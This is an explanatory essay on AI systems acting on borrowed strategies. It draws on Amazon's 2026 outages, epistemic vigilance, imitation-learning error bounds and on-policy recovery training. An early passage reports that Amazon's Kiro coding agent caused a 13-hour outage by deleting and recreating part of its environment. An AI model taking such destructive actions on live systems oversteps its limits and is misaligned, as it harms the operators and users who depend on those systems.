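# Should AI systems avoid borrowed strategies they cannot evaluate on their own?

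## What a borrowed strategy is and what evaluating one requires

A borrowed strategy is one that an AI system took from another source instead of deriving it itself. AI systems often borrow, whether by copying people or other programs, looking up instructions, or acting on the output of other software. Borrowing saves a lot of work, but it goes wrong when the borrower cannot tell whether the strategy suits the case at hand. Amazon described a small example in March 2026. One of its engineers acted on inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred" from "an outdated internal wiki", and an outage on the company's website or app followed.

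This account comes from a statement Amazon published on 11 March to rebut the Financial Times. The company said that only one of several recent outages involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that even the wiki incident had a cause "unrelated to AI". It said an engineering team made a user error and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than they should have.

Press reports give a wider account. *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by Ars Technica, quotes a briefing note for a meeting on 10 March. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", the engineers' term for how much damage one fault can do, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that four high-severity incidents hit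 the retail site in a single week, and that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions of the document. Amazon replied that the meeting was a routine weekly review. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon also denied that junior engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. The same article covers a large outage early that month, which drew more than 22,000 user reports. Amazon attributed it to "a software code deployment", and its statement does not link the outage to the wiki.

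The two sides agree about the wiki but disagree about how often AI tools contributed and what to blame. Amazon had every reason to play down its AI tools' role, so its admission of this one chain of events is the most reliable part of the story. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, thought the admission damaging enough: the tool read outdated documents, the engineer acted on the result, and there were too few safeguards to keep one person's mistake from causing a wide outage.

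A person took the final step in the wiki incident, so it can prove only a limited amount about AI systems acting alone. An earlier case, also disputed, is closer to that situation. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) recounts a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused a 13-hour outage in the company's cloud service in December 2025 by "deleting and then recreating" part of its environment. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The wiki incident is still more useful for clarifying ideas, because every step in it is a separate act of borrowing.

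### Three ways to borrow

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, where each action affects what it faces next. For example, a coding assistant that edits a file, runs the tests and edits again is an agent. An agent's policy is the rule, usually learned, that it uses to pick an action in each situation. A borrowed strategy may be a whole policy or something smaller that the agent follows for a while, such as a plan or procedure.

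Copying in training is the deepest form of borrowing. Developers record the actions of an expert, which may be a person, a program or a stronger model, and train another agent, the imitator, to do the same in the same situations. The recordings usually include little of the expert's reasoning. After training, the borrowed strategy is part of the imitator's policy, so the imitator has no separate source to reread or date to check.

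An agent can also retrieve a plan during a task by searching its notes from earlier tasks or a folder of written instructions, then follow what it finds. The agent can inspect the text, and it can see who wrote it, when, and for what purpose if anyone recorded those things.

An agent may also rely on a tool or another agent. It asks a question and acts on the answer without seeing how the other system reached it. The answer may itself contain a borrowed plan, but the agent can easily mistake it for a plain fact about the world. Researchers have begun to measure how far models trust tools that return wrong results.

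The Amazon case combines retrieval with reliance, since the tool drew on the wiki and the engineer relied on the tool. Amazon's word "inferred" leaves it unclear whether the page contained the bad advice or the tool drew a bad conclusion from a page that was merely old. The engineer could have caught a faulty inference by reading the page, but would have had to check the live system to discover that the page was out of date.

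### Four abilities

Evaluating a borrowed strategy means judging, without relying on its source, whether it fits the situation, is working, and beats the alternatives. An engineer who asks the tool to confirm its suggestion has not evaluated it, because both answers come from the same source. Evaluating a strategy does not require the ability to invent it, since many people can check a procedure they could not have written.

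Evaluating a plan in this sense means being able to identify what it requires of the situation, predict the result of the next step, notice when the plan has failed, and compare it with an alternative. Amazon did not publish the bad advice, so the example here is invented. Suppose the wiki page told engineers to clear a store of temporary data before restarting the checkout service, but the pricing service had come to depend on the same data after the page was written.

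The procedure is safe only if nothing else uses the data. Its author probably did not write that condition down because it was too obvious at the time. Plans usually list the steps and leave out the circumstances that made them work. The engineer therefore has to know that the condition exists and check whether the system meets it now. Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, had this ability in mind when he told Tech Brew that human operators act with "an understanding of the overall environment", while an AI uses whatever it can reach to achieve its goal. As a generalization, this gives people too much credit. The engineer in the wiki case was a human operator, and whatever understanding of the environment the engineer had did not prevent the outage. In the same article, Holger Mueller of Constellation Research proposed the human error rate as the standard for AI code,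 and the same comparison seems right for borrowed plans.

Predicting the next step doesn't require a theory of why the whole plan works. "Checkout will slow down for a minute and then recover" is enough. Such a prediction is useful because it is made before the act, so what happens next can contradict it. It should also cover how far the effects will reach. The engineer in the example gets this wrong even if the checkout forecast is correct, because the damage appears in pricing. Amazon's complaint that its systems let the error have too broad an impact is about the same gap between a change's expected and actual reach.

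If an alarm sounds after the change goes in, the plan may have failed, or something else may have broken at the same moment. By Amazon's account, the outages of that week were separate and unrelated, so an engineer watching the site would have seen several kinds of trouble with several causes. Noticing that a plan has failed therefore requires judging what caused the error messages as well as reading them. Palcuie (2026), in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, speaking as a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, described language models as superhuman at reading through logs during an outage but still weak at telling a cause from a coincidence. An agent with those abilities would find the alarm quickly but might well blame the wrong change. In a long task, delay also increases the harm, because one mistake can lead to situations where further mistakes are more likely, a pattern researchers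 call compounding error.

People most easily forget the last ability, comparison, because a plan that works looks worth following. The engineer had at least three other options: restart checkout without clearing anything, ask whoever ran the service, or wait. Each has drawbacks while customers cannot pay. But an agent that considers only one plan cannot tell whether it is good or just the first one it found, and a retrieved plan tends to come without alternatives.

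An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. Someone may not know why a restart cures a fault and still see within seconds whether it did. A doctor may know exactly what a treatment requires of the patient but have to wait years to learn whether it failed. Saying that an agent "cannot evaluate" a strategy is therefore imprecise, and it matters a good deal which ability the agent lacks.

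### Judging the source

An engineer who cannot judge the advice may still be able to judge its source. Philosophers and psychologists have studied how people do this, and much of what they found also applies to AI systems.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that understanding a message is different from accepting it. The engineer can understand "clear the data, then restart" perfectly and still have no reason to believe it is right. The paper uses "epistemic vigilance" for the checks that people run on what others tell them, and treats these checks as compatible with trust, though not with blind trust. It compares them to walking down a crowded street, where people can trust one another not to collide because everyone watches everyone else a little and looks harder when somebody moves oddly.

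Some philosophers and psychologists hold that people accept what they hear by default and become critical only when circumstances call for it. Sperber and colleagues reply that a listener must already be somewhat watchful to recognise those circumstances. This is also a fairly strong objection to an AI agent examining instructions only when they look suspicious, since an outdated wiki page, for example, looks like any other.

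They add that for humans, the main danger in communication comes from other people's interests and honesty, because other people are generally no more often mistaken than we are. The Amazon case is different. Nothing suggests that anybody lied, so the page would have passed a check on motives, and it may have been entirely correct when it was written.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examines how a layperson can choose between rival experts. Scientists assess a colleague's claims by comparing them with their own opinions, or with the opinions of others whom they have already tested in that way. A layperson has no opinions in the field worth using and so can do neither, but can still consider facts about the speaker. Goldman imagines a driver resting in a parked car with eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe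 the speaker, but loses it on looking up and seeing that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, which the driver can recognise as a problem without knowing anything about cars. Goldman later lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use: the arguments each expert offers, agreement among other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and past track record.

The wiki page was based on direct knowledge when it was written, but it hasn't been updated since. A date on the page would have shown this even to an engineer who didn't understand the procedure. If the engineer relies on a tool's summary of the page, however, the summary may leave out the date. The tool may have an excellent record of summarising documents, but that doesn't make the page current. Judging a source therefore means judging each link in the chain, and every link can hide the one behind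 it.

One philosophical objection to Goldman's kind of evidence is that using it well enough to settle whom to trust takes expertise of its own. For example, we can say that a source has been right before only if somebody was able to tell. A track record also describes past situations, so it supports a plan today only as far as today's situation resembles them. Judging that resemblance means asking again what the plan requires, which is a question about the plan's content.

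### Three candidate rules

Three rules compete as answers to when an AI system should act on a borrowed strategy.

The strict rule is never to act on what you cannot evaluate. It is attractive because nobody has to estimate how bad a failure would be or how good the source is. An engineer who could not say what the wiki procedure required would have stopped and asked. But in the first route of borrowing, an imitator's whole policy comes from someone else, so an imitator that obeyed the rule to the letter might do very little. The rule also depends on the agent knowing when it can no longer judge for itself. So does a proposal by the software developer Boris Tane, which Hochstein (2026) discusses in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Tane wants AI agents to answer alarms on live systems themselves, fix what they can, and call a human only for "something genuinely novel". The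 person who took the final step at Amazon would then be absent from most incidents, and the agents would call nobody if a plan looked familiar but no longer fitted the situation.

A more permissive rule lets an agent act on a strategy it cannot evaluate, but only where errors are visible and reversible. The agent then needs to be able to notice failure, but can do without much of what evaluation otherwise requires, because it can test the plan by trying it. Engineers already work this way when they can. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* draws on the Amazon case to recommend being able to roll changes back and simulating outages to learn how far a fault would spread. Rolling back a change may not undo all the damage, since it can restore a checkout page but not the sales lost while the page was down. The rule also requires someone to predict beforehand that errors will be reversible,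 and for an unfamiliar strategy that may be as hard as any other prediction.

The remaining rule is to act when the source has earned trust. Of the three, only this rule would let an agent use a strategy far beyond its own understanding when the stakes are high, as patients do with surgeons. It fits Wharton's advice to make agents cite up-to-date sources, which gives whoever relies on the agents something to check. But it could easily have led to the wrong decision in the wiki case. An engineer whose tool had been right a hundred times would have had good reason to go ahead, even though all those successes might have come from pages that were still accurate.

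## How small copying errors grow over a long task

Suppose an imitator copies a trustworthy expert and picks the same action 999 times out of 1,000. On a long task, its results can be far more than a thousandth worse than the expert's. Researchers have only recently worked out the conditions under which this happens.

### Learning to predict the expert

The simplest way to copy an expert is behavior cloning. Developers record the situations an expert faced and the action the expert took in each, then train the imitator to predict the action from the situation. The method suits jobs where good behavior is easy to describe in words but hard to capture in a hand-written scoring rule. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives this as the usual reason for copying an expert. Behavior cloning also needs no trial runs, so the imitator breaks nothing while it learns.

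Behavior cloning treats copying like labelling photographs. Mistaking a cat for a dog doesn't change which photograph comes next, but an agent's action affects the situation it faces next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) traces the growth of copying errors to this difference, which breaks standard learning theory's assumption that test situations come from the same source as the training examples.

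Suppose a car learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver, who stays in the middle of the lane almost all the time. On its own, the car takes one bend slightly late and ends up half a metre to the right. Few recordings start from there, so its next prediction is closer to a guess, and a poor guess takes it further right, where there are no recordings.

Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the situations in training and those in use. In the Amazon case, the shift occurred because the live system had changed since someone wrote the wiki page. A cloned driver can cause the shift itself, even if the road has not changed.

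### From ε to T²ε

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates Ross and Bagnell's limit on how much worse an imitator can do than the expert it copies. The limit applies to a task of T steps (the horizon), where each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. If the imitator's action differs from the expert's at an error rate of ε, averaged over the situations that the expert meets, then the imitator's expected total penalty is at most the expert's plus T²ε.

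The proof is mostly counting. Suppose the expert and the imitator start in the same situation and have the same luck. They then pass through the same situations and incur the same penalties until they first choose different actions.

The chance that the imitator and the expert disagree at step t, in the situation the expert reaches there, is εₜ. These chances average ε over the T steps, so they add up to Tε. The imitator can be off the expert's path by a given step only if it disagreed with the expert at that step or an earlier one. The chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. So at any step, the probability that the imitator is off the path is at most Tε.

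The theorem doesn't limit what the imitator does once it is off the path, because ε covers only situations the expert meets. The proof therefore assumes the worst case, an extra cost of 1 at every step from then on. Each step then adds at most Tε to the expected cost, so T steps add at most T × Tε = T²ε. T appears twice because the imitator can make a mistake at any of the T steps, and each mistake can add cost for up to T steps.

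The damage can be this large. If an imitator's errors all fall on the first step, it goes wrong there with probability Tε, and that mistake may spoil all T steps. Ross and colleagues credit the earlier paper with an example that has the same arithmetic. Errors spread evenly over the task do about half as much damage, because a later mistake can spoil fewer steps.

For a worked case, imagine an agent that copies entries into a new database in a fixed order, where one wrong entry throws off every entry after it. While all is well, it errs with probability 0.001 per step. The chance that step t has gone wrong is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, which comes to 0.1% at the first step, 4.9% at the fiftieth and 9.5% at the hundredth. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of bad steps:

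| Steps (T) | If each mistake could be undone at once | If one mistake ruins every later step | The limit, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the number of steps that go wrong. At 1,000 steps, the upper limit on that number is useless because it equals the total number of steps, but more than a third of the steps still go wrong.

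Sometimes a second mistake happens to cancel the first. Ross and colleagues quote a formula from Kääriäinen (2006) that covers this case for an imitator that predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With the same error rate, the formula gives 4.7 wrong steps at T = 100 and 17.7 at T = 200, so these chance corrections hardly help.

Real recovery helps much more. Let u be the most that one wrong action by the imitator can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. Ross and colleagues prove that the imitator's extra cost is then at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to the task's length if u stays small. For example, u is small when a driver can steer back from the edge of the lane. But if the wrong action deletes the only copy of a file, u may be close to T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

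This better bound holds only if ε is the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself reaches, and behavior cloning neither measures nor reduces that rate. The driver's skill at steering back doesn't help the imitator if the recordings never show it. DAgger, a training method introduced in the same paper, therefore collects the expert's answers in situations the imitator reaches.

### When a longer task need not be worse

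For more than a decade, many researchers took the T² result to mean that behavior cloning was a poor choice for long tasks. In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra proved that it need not be. Their result depends on how developers score the imitator in training. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates and extends the result.

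The score is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to the action the expert took. Probabilities multiply along a run, so their logarithms add, and the penalties at each step sum to a penalty on the whole run. Training on this loss means choosing, from a set of candidate policies, the one that makes the complete recorded runs most probable.

Suppose the developers have n recorded runs and N candidate policies, one of which is the expert's own. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the distribution of the imitator's runs and that of the expert's is at most 2 log(N/δ)/n. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and, in the version used here, 2 for distributions with no overlap. With a million candidates, 10,000 runs and a 1% chance that the bound fails, the bound is about 0.004. The formula does not include the number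 of steps, so the bound is the same for runs of ten steps and runs of ten thousand.

A small distance between runs guarantees a small loss of reward only if the total reward is bounded. If a task is scored pass or fail, an agent can lose at most 1, however many steps it takes. If every step can earn or lose a point, the maximum reward grows with the number of steps, T, and the limit on the loss grows in proportion to T, which is still much better than growing with T².

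The two theorems are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer. Foster and his co-authors hold the number of recorded runs fixed, and a longer run contains more examples. If the same policy is used at every step, 200 recorded steps can provide about twice as much information as 100, which can halve the error rate per step.

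In the database example, halving ε to 0.0005 when T doubles to 200 gives 9.7 bad steps instead of 18.8. That is just under 5% of the task, the same share as at 100 steps. The chance of making any mistake also stays at 9.5%, which is the figure that matters if the job passes or fails as a whole.

The guarantee requires, among other conditions, that some candidate policy match the expert exactly, which is hard to satisfy. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when none does, the error can again depend on the horizon T. In some cases, the best candidate is within a small squared distance d of the expert, but log-loss training picks one whose squared distance is on the order of T × d, up to a ceiling. They also prove that no training score that adds up separate penalties for each step can avoid a factor of T in the worst case.

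The recordings contain enough information to remove the factor of T. Rohatgi and colleagues point to a statistical method that does this, but its optimization requires too much computation to be practical. For one simplified class of language models, they show that no efficient method can do much better than using the step-by-step scores, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

### Actions on a continuous scale

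Some actions, such as setting a steering angle, can take any value in a range. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors in imitating such actions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that seem to tolerate small mistakes.

In this family of tasks, the expert is smooth and predictable. The physical system is stable, meaning that the effects of a small nudge die away quickly, both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it. The imitator learns only from recordings and does not know how the system responds to its actions. The main theorem covers imitators that respond smoothly to the current situation, with at most some random noise of a fixed kind. For any algorithm that trains such an imitator, there is a task in the family where the imitator's error when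 it acts for T steps is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the best achievable error on the expert's situations, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

A simpler example from the same paper shows how this happens. Suppose a machine is slightly off target. Without correction, its error will be 1.1 times as large at the next step, either on the same side of the target or on the opposite side. It is impossible to tell which from the recordings, because the expert was never off target. A correction that eliminates the error in one case more than doubles it in the other, and any smooth compromise still lets the error grow in at least one case.

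In the stable systems of the main theorem, an imitator could keep its errors from growing by doing nothing, but then it would not be copying the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues tested this in simulation, and random actions did better than every policy that had learned from the expert. As ordinary behavior cloning trained, it performed worse in use while its error on recordings it had not trained on kept falling, so a developer who tracked only that error would have thought the policy was improving.

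The earlier guarantees are consistent with this because they require an imitator that can match the expert's action exactly most of the time. An imitator almost never matches a steering angle exactly. It may come within a hundredth of a degree every time and still have an ε of 1, since every action differs slightly from the expert's. The limit T²ε is then T², which is uninformative because it exceeds the worst possible cost. Rounding angles to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can grow exponentially.

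This result describes the worst case, which can sometimes be avoided. In simulations, Simchowitz and colleagues found that imitators that commit to several actions at a time avoided the exponential growth in error. They also prove that plain behavior cloning works if the expert's runs vary enough to cover situations near the usual path. These methods don't work for every unstable system. With enough dimensions, the growth factor can reach 2ᵀ, and no policy learned from recordings alone can avoid this, however complex the policy is.

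### Experts who make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the expert makes no errors. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a random draw from a noise distribution replaces the expert's intended action with probability η at each step. The imitator learns from these flawed recordings, and the goal is to perform as well as the expert would without the noise.

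For an imitator that learns only from recordings, the number of runs it needs can grow like 1/(1 − η)ᵀ, where η is the fraction of actions that are noise and T is the number of steps in the task. If one action in a hundred is noise, this factor is about 2.7 for a task of 100 steps and about 23,000 for a task of 1,000. If one bad action spoils the rest of the run, for example, only noise-free runs show how to finish the task properly, and at 1,000 steps roughly one run in 23,000 is noise-free. The number of runs needed can grow this fast even if the learner knows exactly how often noise occurs and what form it takes. The growth becomes a serious problem once η is well above 1/T, so the same error rate can be harmless in a short task and ruinous in a long one.

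Foster and his co-authors' guarantee still applies here, but a noisy expert is less useful to copy. Behavior cloning can copy the expert faithfully from a moderate number of runs, but the imitator then makes the expert's slips too.

In one of two small experiments by Sriraman and colleagues, the expert was a model that had learned to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, writing out its intermediate steps. When the expert's outputs were left intact, behavior cloning learned faster than any of the four alternatives. The researchers then corrupted each output with probability 0.2, along with everything that followed the first error, and behavior cloning learned nothing even after more than a million interactions.

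The other experiment used school mathematics problems, with a small language model learning to copy a larger one. The clean teacher solved about 60% of the problems. The researchers then added noise by making the teacher choose its words much more randomly, until it solved none. The student trained by behavior cloning also solved none, which is unsurprising with so bad a teacher. But one version of on-policy distillation, in which the teacher comments on the student's own attempts, made progress with the same teacher, so the noisy output still contained something worth learning. Even with the clean teacher, behavior cloning did clearly worse than the methods that used the student's attempts. The student was smaller than its teacher and perhaps could not match it exactly, which Rohatgi and colleagues show is the condition that matters.

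### Which case a language-model agent resembles

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Rohatgi and colleagues treat its basic training, predicting the next token of existing text, as a special case of behavior cloning. The resemblance is closest for agents that learn from recorded work. In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer writes that developers commonly train software agents by collecting runs from people or a stronger model, then training a student model on them.

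| What the horizon-free guarantee needs | What can happen otherwise | Does a language-model agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that the imitator can match exactly | Error grows exponentially with T (Simchowitz and colleagues) | Usually, since tokens come from a fixed list |
| A fixed ceiling on total reward | Lost reward grows in proportion to T | Yes, if the task passes or fails as a whole |
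| A candidate policy identical to the expert's | Error grows in proportion to T (Rohatgi and colleagues) | Often not, as when a small model copies a large one |
| Recordings free of the expert's slips | The number of runs needed grows exponentially with T (Sriraman and colleagues) | Often not, since people and models both make slips |

A language-model agent is therefore safer than the continuous-action theorem might suggest, unless it directly controls something like a robot arm. Its main problems are likely to be limited capacity and imperfect experts. Limited capacity is the obvious explanation when a small model copies a large one and falls behind. It cannot explain why behavior cloning also falls behind when teacher and student have the same design, and Sriraman and colleagues built their noise model partly for that case.

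Their model probably exaggerates how much an expert's mistakes hurt an imitator. In a real recording, a programmer may mistype a command, read the error message and fix it. The slip is noise in the theorem's sense, but the repair shows how to recover from an error, which a clean recording does not. Sriraman and colleagues mention an older method, DART, that deliberately disturbs the expert so that the recordings include recoveries. The harm from a mistake therefore depends on what the expert does next, which a single noise rate does not capture.

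It is also unclear what counts as a step for such an agent. One command to a computer may take fifty tokens, so a task of 100 commands has a horizon of 100 if each command is a step, or 5,000 if each token is. The error rate also depends on this choice, because many of the fifty tokens could differ from the expert's without changing what the command does, and each difference would still count as a token error. Putting a measured token error rate into T²ε would therefore be a poor guide to how often the agent fails. The theorems are more useful for identifying which conditions make long tasks risky. They also cover only agents that learn from fixed recordings, so their bounds don't apply to an agent that has since practised on its own.

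### Deviation and judgment

All these results compare the imitator with the expert, regardless of whether the expert was right. If the expert follows an outdated procedure, a perfect copy has an error rate ε of zero. An imitator that noticed the problem and did something better would have a higher ε. So a low error rate is evidence of faithful copying, but an imitator can achieve one without being able to evaluate the strategy.

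The error rate also counts trivial and disastrous differences equally. An agent that differs from the expert once in a thousand steps may only be choosing another file name, or it may be deleting the file. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that an imitator that cannot match its expert, such as a robot whose body and senses differ from a person's, will make some mistakes and must interact with its surroundings to learn which ones are serious and lead to more. Recordings of the expert cannot show this because the expert avoided all those mistakes.

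Of the four abilities that make up evaluation, noticing failure is most closely tied to compounding error. An agent that does not notice it has left the expert's path has no reason to try to return, and it keeps applying a policy to situations the policy was never meant for. Errors can also compound when the agent does notice, because the damage may be permanent or the agent may never have learned how to repair it. The proof of the T²ε bound covers all these cases, since it assumes the worst after the first disagreement with the expert, whatever the cause.

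In the example of the off-target machine, an imitator that sees its position knows that it is off target but not which way to correct. Simchowitz and colleagues show that in this simple case it can find out by taking one action, remembering the machine's old position, and comparing it with the new one to see which way the error moves. It can then remove the error in a single step. This requires using its last action as a test, which a policy that looks only at the present situation cannot do.

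## Training imitators to recover from their own mistakes

Recordings of an expert do not show what to do after one of the imitator's mistakes. The natural remedy is on-policy training, in which the imitator practises and learns from the situations that its own actions produce. It still needs to be given the right answer in those situations, and methods differ mainly in how they provide it.

### Labels from the expert

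DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") gets the answer by asking the expert directly. Ross and colleagues set it out as a loop:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train an imitator on the recordings.
2. Let the imitator do the task.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each situation the imitator reached.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new imitator on everything.
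5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the imitator that does best on a separate check.

When the car that learned from a careful driver drifts toward the edge of the lane, the driver looks at those moments in step 3 and labels them "steer left", so the next round's data include how to get back. The driver only labels the situations and doesn't control the car, so one mistake can still lead to more trouble, which the driver also labels.

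Under the uTε bound from the last section, an imitator's extra cost stays low if one wrong action adds little cost when the expert takes over afterward (a small u) and the imitator rarely errs in the situations it reaches itself (a small ε). DAgger guarantees a low ε for at least one of the imitators it produces. Each round's score is the new imitator's error rate in the situations it reaches. Training on all the data so far means picking the policy that would have done best over all earlier rounds combined. For suitable measures of error, the average score of policies chosen this way approaches ε*, the score of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one round must do as well as the average, so after roughly uT rounds, at least one imitator's cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε* plus a constant.

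If u is 2 and the error rate is 0.001, the imitator does worse than the expert by at most 2 plus that constant over a task of 1,000 steps, compared with behavior cloning's limit of 1,000. But u is small only if the expert can recover from the imitator's mistakes, and ε* is small only if some policy can match the expert in all the situations collected, including those the mistakes led to. The proof also assumes unlimited practice runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds it requires grows with the square of uT.

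Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a human supplied the correct steering on a track floating in space. Behavior cloning did not improve with more data because the human's laps were nearly all alike. A kart trained with an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds of training, while DAgger's kart stopped falling after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck right against one, a position missing from its data. DAgger's Mario also got stuck there in early rounds, which added that position to its data, so it learned how to get out.

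### Handing over partway

On-policy distillation is the closest equivalent of DAgger for language models. The imitator writes a response, and a stronger model computes the probability it would have given each token. Training then moves the imitator's probabilities toward the stronger model's. The imitator gets feedback on every token, which is far more than it would get from a pass or fail at the end of a long task.

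Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, tested whether language-model agents drift away from the experts they imitate. They used two imitators that had learned to fix software bugs from recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 50 times on ten bugs. At each turn, they converted the run's history into a list of numbers representing its content and measured how far the imitators' histories were from the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. Different samples of the expert's own runs stayed close together. The measure reflects wording as well as substance, so part of the growing distance may come from harmless differences in style that accumulate in the history.

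In Lauffer and colleagues' remedy, on-policy expert correction, the imitator starts the task and the expert takes over at a random turn, up to turn 30, and finishes it. The expert isn't told that another model did the earlier work. In one run, the imitator spent 29 turns failing to find the bug, and the expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it. Lauffer and colleagues kept only runs whose fix passed the software's tests, threw out runs with long repetitive stretches, and trained the imitator only on the expert's turns.

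DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply here, because the expert's actions affect everything that happens after the handover. But the tests can show whether the expert's actions work, which DAgger can't do because nobody carries out the actions the expert suggests.

The table shows how many bugs the larger imitator fixed after different kinds of further training, out of the 500 real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test.

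| Further training | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| Corrections, with training on the imitator's own turns too | 31.8% |

The even mix fixed 23 more bugs than about 2,000 expert runs alone, a relative gain of 13%. As the last row shows, training on the imitator's own turns wiped out nearly the whole gain, even though all those turns came from runs that ended in success. On-policy training needs to expose an imitator to the situations its mistakes lead to, without training it to repeat those mistakes.

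It is less clear that the corrections taught recovery. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the failed runs by cause. Among those that never submitted a fix, 50% were stuck in a loop when the model had trained on 3,000 expert runs, and 54% when it had trained on the best mix with corrections. Getting out of a loop is one of the simplest kinds of recovery, and the corrections don't seem to have helped with it. Later handovers, which give the imitator more time to make mistakes, beat the earliest ones by only 1.6 percentage points.

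### One early mistake

*PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang et al., 2026) measured recovery directly in ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating an egg. A program that sees the whole state of the game can work out the fewest turns needed to finish. *PIVOTOPD* calls an action a pivotal mistake if it increases that number or makes the task impossible. Three models failed 262 of 420 runs, and 155 of the failures (59%) contained a pivotal mistake. The first pivotal mistake typically came between turns 8 and 12 of the 30 allowed, and the models then spent about 20 more turns without recovering.

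He and colleagues replayed 72 of these failures, all from a model with 8 billion parameters, and changed one thing at a time:

| Change to the run | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Correct action at a random later turn | 17% |
| Correct action in place of the mistake | 59% |
| Mistake left in, correct action at the next two turns | 58% |

Guiding the model after the mistake worked as well as preventing the mistake. Most of the damage therefore came from what the model did next, as one would expect if it had never learned to recover.

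Ordinary on-policy distillation hardly reduced failures after a pivotal mistake. They fell only from 51% to 49% of tasks, while the model's overall failure rate fell from 79% to 56%. The model learned to avoid the original mistake but not what to do instead. The typical probability of the mistake dropped from 0.999 to below 0.00001, but the probability of the correct action stayed below 0.01 at every pivotal turn.

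This follows from how a model learns from its own attempts. The average push toward the correct action in training is p times the difference between that action's score and the average score, where p is the probability that the model takes the action. When p is 0.001, the push is tiny, however good the action is. In eight attempts at the task, a typical number in this kind of training, the model has less than a 1% chance of taking the action even once.

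PivotOPD avoids this problem by supplying the action. An expert model reads the finished run, knowing how it ended, and picks out a few turns where the imitator may have gone wrong. It names a better action for each of these turns and a good action for the next turn or two. For each action, a copy of the imitator receives the action as a hint and writes a response that leads to it. The imitator then trains on this response without seeing the hint. How strongly training pushes the imitator toward the action now depends on how likely the action is with the hint, not without it. In 78% of failed runs, at least one of the expert's picks was within a turn of the first true pivotal mistake, at least twice the rate for random picks.

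In replays of the same 72 mistakes, the untrained model recovered 8% of the time, and the model trained with ordinary on-policy distillation recovered 20% of the time. A version of PivotOPD that trained only on avoiding mistakes reached 46%, and the full method reached 73%. The full method did better than the untrained model on 60 of the 72 mistakes and worse on none.

An agent that recovers better doesn't always finish many more tasks. With a smaller model, the full method completed 73.7% of ALFWorld tasks and the version without recovery training completed 72.5%, perhaps because an agent that avoids most pivotal mistakes seldom needs to recover. Recovery training mattered more in a simulated web shop, where it raised the best validation score by 21.5 points. He and colleagues also report a gain of 3.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, but that run included no recovery training, so it is still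 unknown whether recovery training helps with real software.

### When the expert is out of its depth

DAgger assumes that the expert gives the right answer in any state the imitator reaches. This is reasonable when the expert is a driver looking at a car near the edge of the lane. It is less reasonable when the expert is a language model that must continue a long history full of steps it would never have taken, because the expert then faces a distribution shift too.

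*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of training histories as a trade-off. At each step, the gap between the ideal training objective and the one in use is at most 2B × D + E. Here B is the largest possible loss, and D is the distance between the histories used in training and those the imitator will meet, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. E is the average error from trusting the expert's answers. Training on the imitator's own histories makes D zero but may make E large, while training on the expert's histories keeps E small but increases D.

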